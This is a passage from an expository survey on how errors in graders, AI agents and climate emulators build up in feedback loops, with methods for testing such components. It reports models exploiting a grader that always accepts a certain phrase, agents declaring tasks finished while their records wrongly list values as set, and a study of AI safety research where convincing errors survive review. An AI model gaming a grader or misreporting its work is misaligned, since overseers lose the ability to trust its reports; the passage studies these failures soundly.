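Picking the highest score creates a bias even if every score is unbiased. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each score contains independent noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The higher score exceeds the average of the two by half the difference between them. That difference has a standard deviation of s√2 and an average size of 2s/√π, so the higher score overstates its answer's quality by s/√π on average, or about 0.56s. The average overstatement grows to about 1.54s for the best of ten equally good answers, 2.5s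 for the best of a hundred, and 3.2s for the best of a thousand.

When the answers really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true quality of ten answers also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation t, then

**average overstatement = 1.54 × s²/√(t² + s²)**

When t = s = 1, the best-scoring answer appears to be 2.18 above average but is only 1.09 above, because half of its apparent advantage is noise.

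Many graders give the same answer the same score every time, so their errors repeat, as a network's do when its input barely changes. If the grader instead drew new noise each time, an answer overrated by chance would lose its advantage the next time the model wrote it. Training compares thousands of kinds of answer and, because the errors repeat, keeps favoring those the grader overrates. A grader's errors can therefore average to zero over the answers in an offline test and still be mostly positive over the answers the trained model writes.

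Some evidence from real graders fits this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak grader checked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger grader, this share did not show a similar rise.

The same effect occurs in value-based reinforcement learning, where a program estimates the long-term value of each possible action. It updates each estimate to the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimate among the next actions, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With ten equally good actions and noise s in each estimate, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54s on average. The next update passes this error on to an earlier estimate, as in the simple loop with a = γ. If the noise persists in all the estimates, the bias B satisfies B = γ(B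 + 1.54s), which gives B = 1.54γs/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the estimates end up almost 14s too high.

### Training that settles on a wrong result

Training can look stable even when its signal is biased. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple case in which training moves steadily towards a single best setting of the parameters. If every update contains a constant bias, training still converges, but to a different setting. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how common it is, because neural networks do not meet its assumptions.

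With only one adjustable number, the result follows from the simple loop. Let x be its distance from the best value, h the strength of the pull towards that value, and η the learning rate:

**x(t+1) = (1 − ηh)·x(t) − η·(b + noise)**

The offset settles at −b/h, which does not depend on the learning rate η. Noise with standard deviation s causes a typical deviation of about s√(η/2h), which shrinks as η does. For h = 1, b = 0.1 and s = 1, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the effect of the noise from 0.23 to 0.02, but the offset stays at 0.1. Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the result look steadier without reducing the bias.

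Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate worked solutions to school mathematics problems. In the solutions to problems about percentages, ratios and fractions, they multiplied the final answer by 1.25. The training loss, which measures the mismatch with the solutions provided, fell smoothly from 0.237 to 0.007 and gave no sign that these answers were wrong. Accuracy on these problems fell from 67 to 6 percent, while accuracy on the others fell only from 77 to 70 percent.

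In another experiment, researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward for a million steps, then subtracted 1 from every reward. The robot's true performance fell by 30 to 42 percent. Subtracting a constant would have no effect if the algorithm compared answers within a group. It probably mattered here because a trial ends when the robot falls, so losing a point at every step reduces the reward for staying upright.

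A further experiment tested random error, although the paper describes it as a form of bias. The researchers reversed the sign of each advantage with probability p, which multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2p. The table shows the change in true performance after a million more steps, for the hopping robot and a walking one:

| p | Average signal | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
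| 0.3 | 0.4 | −21% | +15% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −84% | −44% |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | −98% | −98% |

As with J, the damage was severe once the average signal became negative. But performance also fell sharply when the average signal was zero. The random changes no longer had a signal to counteract them, and most random changes to a well-trained controller make it worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether new data could correct a settled error. In 19 simulated searches for the best experimental conditions, the program had come to prefer a good region to a better one. Ten accurate measurements at random locations did not change its preference in any of the searches. Five measurements near the better region changed it in all 19, but the researchers had to know where that region was to take them.

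### Corrections for random error

If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the relation

**average score = J × true score + false-positive rate**

The backward correction estimates the true score by subtracting the grader's false-positive rate from each score and dividing by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7, so a score of 1 becomes 1.29 and a score of 0 becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0. When J is small, the division greatly magnifies the noise.

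The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each accepted answer by that rate, here 0.2, and each rejected answer by that rate minus 1, here −0.8. The average weight is zero for correct answers and −J, or −0.7, for wrong ones, so the update points in the right direction on average, without any division. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a sample of the rejected answers to a small second grader.

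With a real rule-based checker, correcting for the grader's errors raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. The forward correction also helped when the error rate depended on the format of the answer. In that test, accuracy was 20.3 percent before training, 17.6 percent after training without the correction, and 31.9 percent after training with it. But both corrections use one average error rate for all answers. If a grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers overall but every wrong answer of one kind, subtracting 0.1 from the score still leaves answers of that kind with most of their undeserved reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on the answer.

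Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on a dataset in which half the answer keys were wrong. Even with the true error rates, the correction did not consistently improve on ordinary training. The average error rate of 50 percent is not accurate for any individual question, because the grader is always right about the key on half the questions and always wrong about it on the rest.

Gupta and Joshi list two other methods with similar limits. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the training signal much as Cai and colleagues do, and make the same assumption about the errors. The other method, for training models that handle both images and text, had been tested only against randomly corrupted labels. Neither group's corrections had been tested against false positives that a model can learn to produce, the kind that caused the collapses in the arithmetic experiments.

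## Independent and shared errors in chains of language-model steps

A grader's errors change a language model over many rounds of training. When the finished model works as an agent, its own errors can affect its later inputs within a single task. An agent carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a booking system. At each step, the model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, including its own earlier reasoning and actions, then writes the next action.

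In this feedback loop, an error can come back because it stays in the record and because its effects stay in any files or databases the agent has changed. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong night, the wrong date is in both its notes and the hotel's system, and the agent may then book a flight to match.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task because nothing corrects it. The chance of completing T steps without an error is then pᵀ. With 99 percent success per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

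*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how much small gains in accuracy matter. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps.

Real agents catch some of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected 18.74 percent of its faulty steps in two sets of tool-using tasks. If those corrections undid all the damage, an error rate of 1 percent per step would effectively fall to 0.81 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37 to 44 percent.

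Steps and attempts are also not independent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in which assuming that repeated attempts were independent overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

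The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They scored turn 100 by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse after one with errors. The error rate therefore depends on the state of the loop, as it does for a learned driving system that has strayed from the middle of the road.

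Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For the other models, deleting old turns from the record helped.

An old error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a list of records and number each one. Without intervention, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message began with the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. The model's count behaves like an accumulator, and the supplied count is an outside reference that corrects it.

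Newer models are still affected by mistakes in their history. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to a problem into the conversation before asking the model to solve it. Performance fell by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini reasoned before it answered, so reasoning may offer less protection when the earlier mistake concerns the same question. In smaller models, training with deliberate errors in the history improved performance after such mistakes by 43 to 60 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning. Like DAgger, this training adds the missing examples of how to recover.

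Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that removing errors from an agent's record, a fix these results might suggest, can backfire when the errors remain in the environment. They stopped agents in 319 situations where a wrong value had gone into a planning grid, edited the record but not the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few unsolved squares that the new model got right.

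A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note with no useful content. Rewriting the record as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent. The two edits also differed in wording and position, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of honesty. Mismatches between the record and the grid also arise without editing. In the runs that supplied these situations, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid contained a wrong value that the record listed as successfully set.

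Deleting old turns worked in Sinha and colleagues' task because the text was the only place where an error could persist.

### What voting can remove

A model's output is usually somewhat random, so a developer can ask it for several answers at each step and take the most common one. If each of three answers is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, at least two are wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. But if something in the question leads all three to the same mistake, the most common answer is still wrong.

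The table shows the chance of completing 100 steps when each answer is wrong 1 percent of the time. In the last column, about half the errors occur in every answer to the same step.

| Answers per step | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 61% |

With shared errors, more votes can't raise the chance above 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent.

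*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can keep a chain of over a million steps free of errors when the errors of individual model calls are nearly independent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model did not see the rest of the history, so it could not be influenced by reading old mistakes.

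The program kept asking for answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

**pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ)**

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of completing the puzzle without error, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

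The errors were not completely independent. If they had been, the first two votes would have been expected to both be wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened on many more when the program accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The formula also shows when voting fails. If the right answer to a step has a probability of 0.6, it wins 77 percent of the time with a required lead of three votes and 98 percent with a lead of ten. If its probability is 0.4, these figures fall to 23 and 2 percent, so voting with a lead of ten turns an error that happens in most attempts into one that happens almost every time.

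Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on a few the model was usually wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, solved the puzzle:

| Pieces per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
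|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

In the last column, whenever the model's first answers disagreed, it predicted eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, and the program pooled the predictions for the disputed move. The model often predicted a move correctly later in a sequence even if it usually got that move wrong when it came first. Changing the context therefore made the errors less alike, which repeating the same question could not do.

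### How many votes a panel is worth

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests combining votes from several models. Developers already do this when they use a panel of language models to judge text quality.

Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is s²(1+(n−1)r)/n, whereas for m independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of votes:

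**m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)**

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones.

Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges provide about two effective votes, which implies an average correlation of (9/2 − 1)/8, or about 0.44. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Kohli (2026) ran four tests on nine models from seven developers. Three tests were about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the reference. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers.

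| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench and slightly lower on the main test. Using models from different companies helped little, because pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. Agreement was also weak evidence of correctness. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those.

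Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions on which people also disagreed. But on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

The formula can underestimate the remaining error, because a correlation measures only errors that vary from item to item. If every judge scored every answer one point too high, r would not change, and adding judges would not remove the error.

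### "The Hot Mess of AI"

Voting helps most when a model's answers to the same question vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation. They wanted to know whether more capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

In most tests, they put each question to the same model at least 30 times. They split the error into squared bias and variance, as for the emulators in the introduction, but averaged over repeated answers to one question. Incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake. If a model gives the right answer nine times out of ten and the same wrong answer the tenth time, the squared-error version of incoherence is 0.9.

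The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repair (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and, in software repair, with the number of actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so incoherence did not rise only because harder questions take longer.

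The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In an artificial task where networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what developers wanted, and warn that a badly chosen objective would add a bias that could dominate as models improve.

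Their variance is measured across separate runs that start from the same question, but whether errors cancel in a loop depends on how they vary from step to step within one run. Suppose an agent's count becomes wrong by 10 early in every run, too high in half the runs and too low in the other half, and later steps never correct it. The bias across runs is then zero and the incoherence is 1, even though the error within each run stays constant and does not cancel.

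Averaging could therefore reduce errors when incoherence is high, though those errors may still be harmful. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent often can't average over its actions, because it can't return the world to its earlier state and try again.

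### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a much slower chain, in which each generation of AI agents helps research whether the next one is safe. The agents and human researchers combine their findings into an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new generation, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

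The argument starts from research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about behaviour in the real world. Reviewers catch the mistakes they can recognize, so the ones that remain are mostly those they can't. Suppose some work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95 percent of the obvious errors but only 10 percent of the subtle ones. About 4.5 obvious and 9 subtle errors remain, so the subtle share rises from 10 to 67 percent. Training agents to win reviewers' approval strengthens this effect, because it rewards mistakes that look convincing. The errors that survive review may therefore be similar from run to run, even if most of an agent's errors vary.

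The surviving errors may also be shared, because agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make similar mistakes, and their papers may rely on the same assumptions. Suppose ten papers each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all ten would be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 10 percent.

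Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in automated research. Kohli's results offer some support. Panels of ten people had an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tests, about twice as many as the nine models. However, Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing labels from pooled answers, and classifying sentences is very different from doing research. Bowkis and colleagues argue from theory and do not measure how often such errors pass review.

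In many fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because the mistake might become apparent only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

Meyerson and colleagues are more hopeful that dividing work into small steps will make AI systems easier to check and control. Bowkis and colleagues agree that smaller questions can be easier to judge, but say some will still require judgements on which experts disagree. They also argue that current methods for combining the answers into one estimate do not handle shared uncertainty well enough.

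## Applying emulator tests to AI components

Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that nobody can check until it is too late. Climate modellers are often better placed, because they can run the same model with and without a component and compare the results. Their tests of emulators, random errors and new software fit together into a sequence of six steps:

1. Choose the reference and the outcomes that matter, and decide how much change in each outcome is acceptable. Researchers who do this afterwards can pick the outcomes on which the component did well.
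2. Measure the component's error offline: its average in each kind of situation, its spread, and its correlation in time and space. A single accuracy score combines errors that have very different effects in a loop.
3. Run the host system on the reference, with artificial noise of the measured spread and correlation. This shows what the noise does on its own. The 2003 test of McICA was an early experiment of this kind.
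4. Replace the noise with small constant offsets of known size. Their effects give a yardstick for the other results, as the slightly brighter sun did for Räisänen and colleagues.
5. Run the component itself in the host system many times, and compare the results with runs on the reference. Only this step includes the errors that arise because the component affects its own inputs.
6. Repeat the tests when the host system changes, because an error that fades in one host can build up in another.

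Climate modellers have published work on each of these steps, mostly in separate studies. Combining the steps into one procedure and applying it to robots, graders and agents are both inferences.

### What stored inputs leave out

*Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (Krasnopolsky, 2020) lists the offline errors of four radiation emulators. Their typical errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.49 K per day, and their biases were 40 to 1,100 times smaller. Averages over a whole test set can't rule out bias under particular conditions, even though these figures look ideal for a feedback loop.

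But Krasnopolsky agrees with Jeß and colleagues that only online runs can show whether errors are small enough. Parallel runs with the original scheme provided that evidence for these emulators.

A test on stored inputs can also miss a fault in the code that prepares the inputs. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes such a case. An AI agent translated NICAM, a global atmosphere model, from Fortran to C++. The agent ran each translated routine on inputs saved from the original model and checked that the outputs agreed with the original's, usually to about 13 digits.

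The physics routines passed when tested separately, but when they ran together, the infrared radiation reaching the ground was systematically wrong. The saved inputs used in the tests included the correct surface temperature, but the running model had to calculate it during start-up, and the translated code lacked that step. Comparing the translation with the original over 30 or 60 time steps was enough to expose the problem.

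Short online tests don't necessarily predict long-term behaviour either. In *Probabilistic Emulation of a Global Climate Model with Spherical DYffusion*, Rühling Cachay, Henn and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of emulators' five-day forecasts with that of their ten-year averages. They found only a weak relationship, which they attribute to small systematic errors that build up.

### How many runs to make

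Suppose researchers make n runs with the reference and n with the component, and an outcome has standard deviation s across runs of the same system. The difference between the two average outcomes then has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of s√(2/n). A t-test divides the measured difference by an estimate of this error.

By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 percent of the time. With many runs, this requires a ratio of about 1.96. For an 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d = 2.8 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

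**runs per arm ≈ 16s²/d²**

| Smallest change to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| s | 16 |
| 0.5s | 64 |
| 0.25s | about 250 |
| 0.1s | about 1,600 |

The formula is too optimistic for very few runs, because the estimate of s is then uncertain. Three runs per arm can reliably detect only changes of about 3s or larger.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two systems behave alike. If 16 runs per arm give identical averages, the true difference could still be as large as 0.7s. With thousands of runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. It is safer to calculate the range of differences consistent with the data and accept the component only if the whole range lies within the limit chosen at the start.

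The runs must also be independent. *Cleaner air strengthens the Pacific trade winds* (2026) compares scenarios using several climate models, each with several runs. Treating every run as independent gave confidence intervals 1.4 to 4.3 times too narrow, as if the study had 2 to 18 times as much data, so the paper treats each model as a single unit. By the same reasoning, a thousand trials of one trained robot controller show how that controller behaves, but give little information about what a second training run would produce.

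Researchers can use fewer runs if both arms share the same random events, as Campos-Náñez and colleagues did with glucose meters. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, about 25 pairs can replace 250 unpaired runs per arm. This works less well for climate models, because chaos soon makes paired runs as different as unrelated ones.

### False alarms among many outcomes

A hundred independent tests at the 5 percent level give five false alarms on average. Zeman and Schär (2022), in *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences*, calculate that nine or more occur 6.3 percent of the time, so it takes ten significant results to show a real difference between two models at the same 5 percent level. With 10,000 tests it takes 537, or 5.37 percent.

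However, neighbouring places tend to be warm or cold together, so false alarms come in clusters and their number varies more than it would if outputs were independent. To account for this, Zeman and Schär run the old model twice, producing a reference ensemble and a control ensemble. They compare many random subsets of the two, place by place, and record how often the tests find a difference where none exists. They then compare the new model with the reference ensemble in the same way. The new model fails if its average share of significant results reaches a level that the control exceeds only 5 percent of the time.

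The control also helps with outcomes like rainfall, which is zero in many places at any given time. Tests on such outcomes detect few differences even between two very different models, so a fixed threshold of 5 percent would be misleading.

### Ensemble consistency tests

Climate modellers developed many of these methods to check software. The same model may round numbers differently on a new computer, and chaos amplifies the tiny differences into different weather. *HECT* (2020) describes the resulting problem as distinguishing natural variation from an error that changes the climate. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), a statistical test can help when nobody expects the change to alter the scientific conclusions.

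The US National Center for Atmospheric Research used to check its Community Earth System Model on a new machine by simulating about 400 years and asking a senior scientist to approve the results. In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) replaced this with an automatic test. They ran the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year each, changing only the starting temperatures, by around a hundred-trillionth of a degree.

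The test takes global annual averages of 120 variables from each run. Many of these rise and fall together, so the test converts them into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and uses the first 50. It needs only three runs of the new version. The new version fails if at least three of the same components are more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average in at least two of the runs. These settings give a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

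Baker and colleagues checked what the test could detect by making 11 changes that they expected to alter the climate. This serves the same purpose as injecting known offsets. The test detected ten of the changes but missed one to the smoothing of small-scale motions, which mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain and hardly shows in a global annual average.

In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues shortened the test to about five hours of simulated time, which cut the computation for each run by a factor of about 70. This version uses values at a single moment instead of annual averages. Zeman and Schär report that it did detect small changes in smoothing. In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) extended the method to another model, MPAS.

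Ren and colleagues used a simpler version of this test to check their finished translation. They did 100 ten-day runs each of the original and translated models and compared 59 quantities. In both sets of runs, 95.3 percent of the values were within two standard deviations of the original model's average.

This is good evidence against a large error, but counting values outside that range is an insensitive test for bias in any one quantity. If a quantity shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the expected number of runs outside the range would rise only from 4.6 to 6.3 in 100. A t-test on the same runs would detect the shift about 80 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues also compared the full distributions, which overlapped substantially.

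Learned components probably need both short and long tests. Zeman and Schär found that small changes to a model were often detectable only in the first few hours, before chaotic variation hid them. The effects of a small bias in an emulator, however, can emerge only after years.

Emulators also need a different passing standard. A correct translation should reproduce the original climate except for chance differences, but an emulator has some error by design and would fail any consistency test given enough runs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the differences their test detects may not matter for the climate. Comparing an emulator's differences with known offsets helps to show whether they matter.

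### The noise floor

Even a perfect emulator would not match the reference's averages exactly, because both sets of averages come from a limited number of simulated years. The remaining difference is the noise floor. It is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of independent years, so the floor for 100 years is a tenth of the floor for one year.

In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) used the noise floor to judge a neural network that emulates the whole atmosphere and is connected to a simple ocean model. They tested it with three times the present level of carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data. Its errors were 54 to 96 percent smaller than those of a coarse version of the original physical model, but they were still above the noise floor for every variable. Comparing the emulator only with the coarse model would have made it look better than it was.

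Clark and colleagues estimated the floor by comparing 5-year and 10-year averages with a 50-year average that included the same years. Their estimate is probably too low. If the years are independent, two separate 50-year averages would differ by about 50% more than the estimate, so a variable slightly above the estimated floor may not be biased.

The same emulator failed more clearly when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. The simulated atmosphere warmed almost at once to its eventual temperature instead of over several years, which violated conservation of energy. Good results in several steady climates had not shown how the emulator would behave during a transition.

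Rühling Cachay and colleagues measured their noise floor with ten separate ten-year runs of the reference model. Their emulator's errors averaged 50 percent above that floor. Bias and random error combine as squares, so if the emulator varies as much as the reference, an error 1.5 times the floor implies a bias of √(1.5² − 1), or about 1.1 times the floor. Averaging 25 emulator runs reduced the excess only to 29 percent, because averaging can't remove bias.

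Internal variability can change which emulator performs best on a benchmark. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) examined ClimateBench, a benchmark in which emulators predict the climate that results from a given path of emissions. Its target values are averages of three climate model runs, which still contain 58 percent of the random variation of a single run. On this benchmark, linear regression beat a neural network with 100 million parameters on three of the four variables, including rainfall.

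Lütjens and colleagues then used another climate model with 50 runs for each emissions path, which reduces the random variation to 14 percent. A neural network now predicted rainfall more accurately than the regression, though the regression was still more accurate for temperature. With only a few runs, the network had partly learned slow random fluctuations that would not recur. A simple method can therefore score better on a benchmark with noisy targets even if a more complex one would better predict the real effect of emissions.

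### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a neural network estimates a car's position in its lane from camera images, and a controller steers towards the centre. All the numbers in this example are invented. The network reads 3 cm too far to the right on average, and its random error has a standard deviation of 20 cm. Ten times a second, the car's distance x from the centre changes according to

**x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) − 0.1·(error in the reading) + push**

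Wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways. With perfect readings, steady winds and slopes typically shift the car's average position by 12 cm from one drive to the next, and gusts make it wander by 10 cm within a drive. The total spread is √(12² + 10²), or 15.6 cm. When the car is centred, its wheels are 80 cm from the lines.

The engineers use the exact position in a simulator as the reference. They accept an average shift of up to 5 cm and up to one second per hour with a wheel over a line.

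They next measure the network's errors on 20,000 stored images. The offset is about 3 cm by day, at night and on curves, so the errors show no sign of conditional bias. But successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, so the images are equivalent to only about 1,050 independent ones. The offset is therefore uncertain by 0.6 cm, instead of the 0.14 cm that independent errors would give.

The engineers then let the car steer by its exact position and add artificial errors to the reading. The times in the last column assume that the car's position follows a bell curve:

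| Error added to the reading | Average position | Spread | Time over a line, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | centre | 15.6 cm | 0.001 s |
| Independent noise, 20 cm | centre | 16.3 cm | 0.003 s |
| Noise with correlation 0.9, 20 cm | centre | 21.1 cm | 0.5 s |
| Offset of 3 cm | 3 cm left | 15.6 cm | 0.002 s |
| Offset of 10 cm | 10 cm left | 15.6 cm | 0.01 s |
| Offset of 23 cm | 23 cm left | 15.6 cm | 0.5 s |
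| Correlated noise and 3 cm offset | 3 cm left | 21.1 cm | 0.6 s |

The correlated noise puts the wheels over a line as often as an offset of 23 cm would, even though it does not move the car's average position. The network's actual offset of 3 cm adds little to how often this happens. If the test had used independent noise of the same size, the network would have looked almost harmless.

The combined errors are within both limits, so the engineers next run the network itself on simulated camera images. The average position has a standard deviation of 12 cm between drives, so detecting a shift of 3 cm, or 0.25 standard deviations, takes about 250 drives per arm. If the simulator repeats the same roads and winds in both arms, paired ten-minute drives differ by only about 1.1 cm apart from the shift, so a few pairs are enough.

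Suppose the car settles 6 cm to the left instead of the expected 3 cm. One possible reason is that the network outputs only half of any distance from the centre, perhaps because its training images came from well-centred cars. The controller then corrects only half as strongly, which doubles the effects of the offset, wind and slope. The network fails the 5 cm limit, although it was expected to pass based on the tests with injected errors.

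Finally, suppose the engineers fix this fault and later install a controller that responds three times as strongly. With perfect readings, the spread falls from 15.6 to 7.3 cm. With the network, it falls only from 21.1 to 19.1 cm, because the stronger controller also follows the noise more closely. Noise from the unchanged network now causes 85 percent of the variance in the car's position, up from 45 percent, which makes the network the main limit on how well the car drives.

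Baker and colleagues report that the climate modelling centre's software engineers create a new ensemble whenever a scientific update is known to alter the model's climate, which happens several times a year.

### When no reference can run

A simulator gives the car's exact position, but no such reference exists for the quality of a long research report. Climate projections have a similar problem because nobody can yet observe the climate of 2050. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes several substitutes. A model must first pass basic physical checks, such as conserving energy. It must then match observations made after 2015, which developers have to keep out of its training data, and reproduce climates from the distant past.

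Watson-Parris and colleagues also propose perfect-model tests, which treat an existing climate model's simulated future as the truth. A data-driven model must predict that future from the simulated past alone. They consider a match with recent observations necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy projection.

Developers could test a grader of research reports in a similar way, though this is an inference from the climate work. They could train a weaker grader on a sample of a strong model's verdicts, then treat the strong model's verdicts as the truth in all six steps. This would show how a grader's errors affect training, but not whether the strong model's verdicts are right.

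Without a stand-in, developers can still measure offline error on cases that experts can judge. They can also add extra noise or offsets to the component's output and measure how much worse the system gets. This second test measures the host's sensitivity, but it can't reveal an offset the component already had.

### Hosts that learn, rare failures and people

Injecting random noise can give false reassurance if the host learns to exploit errors. In the arithmetic experiments, the models coped with most random grading errors but could collapse when the grader always accepted a phrase that the models could learn to use.

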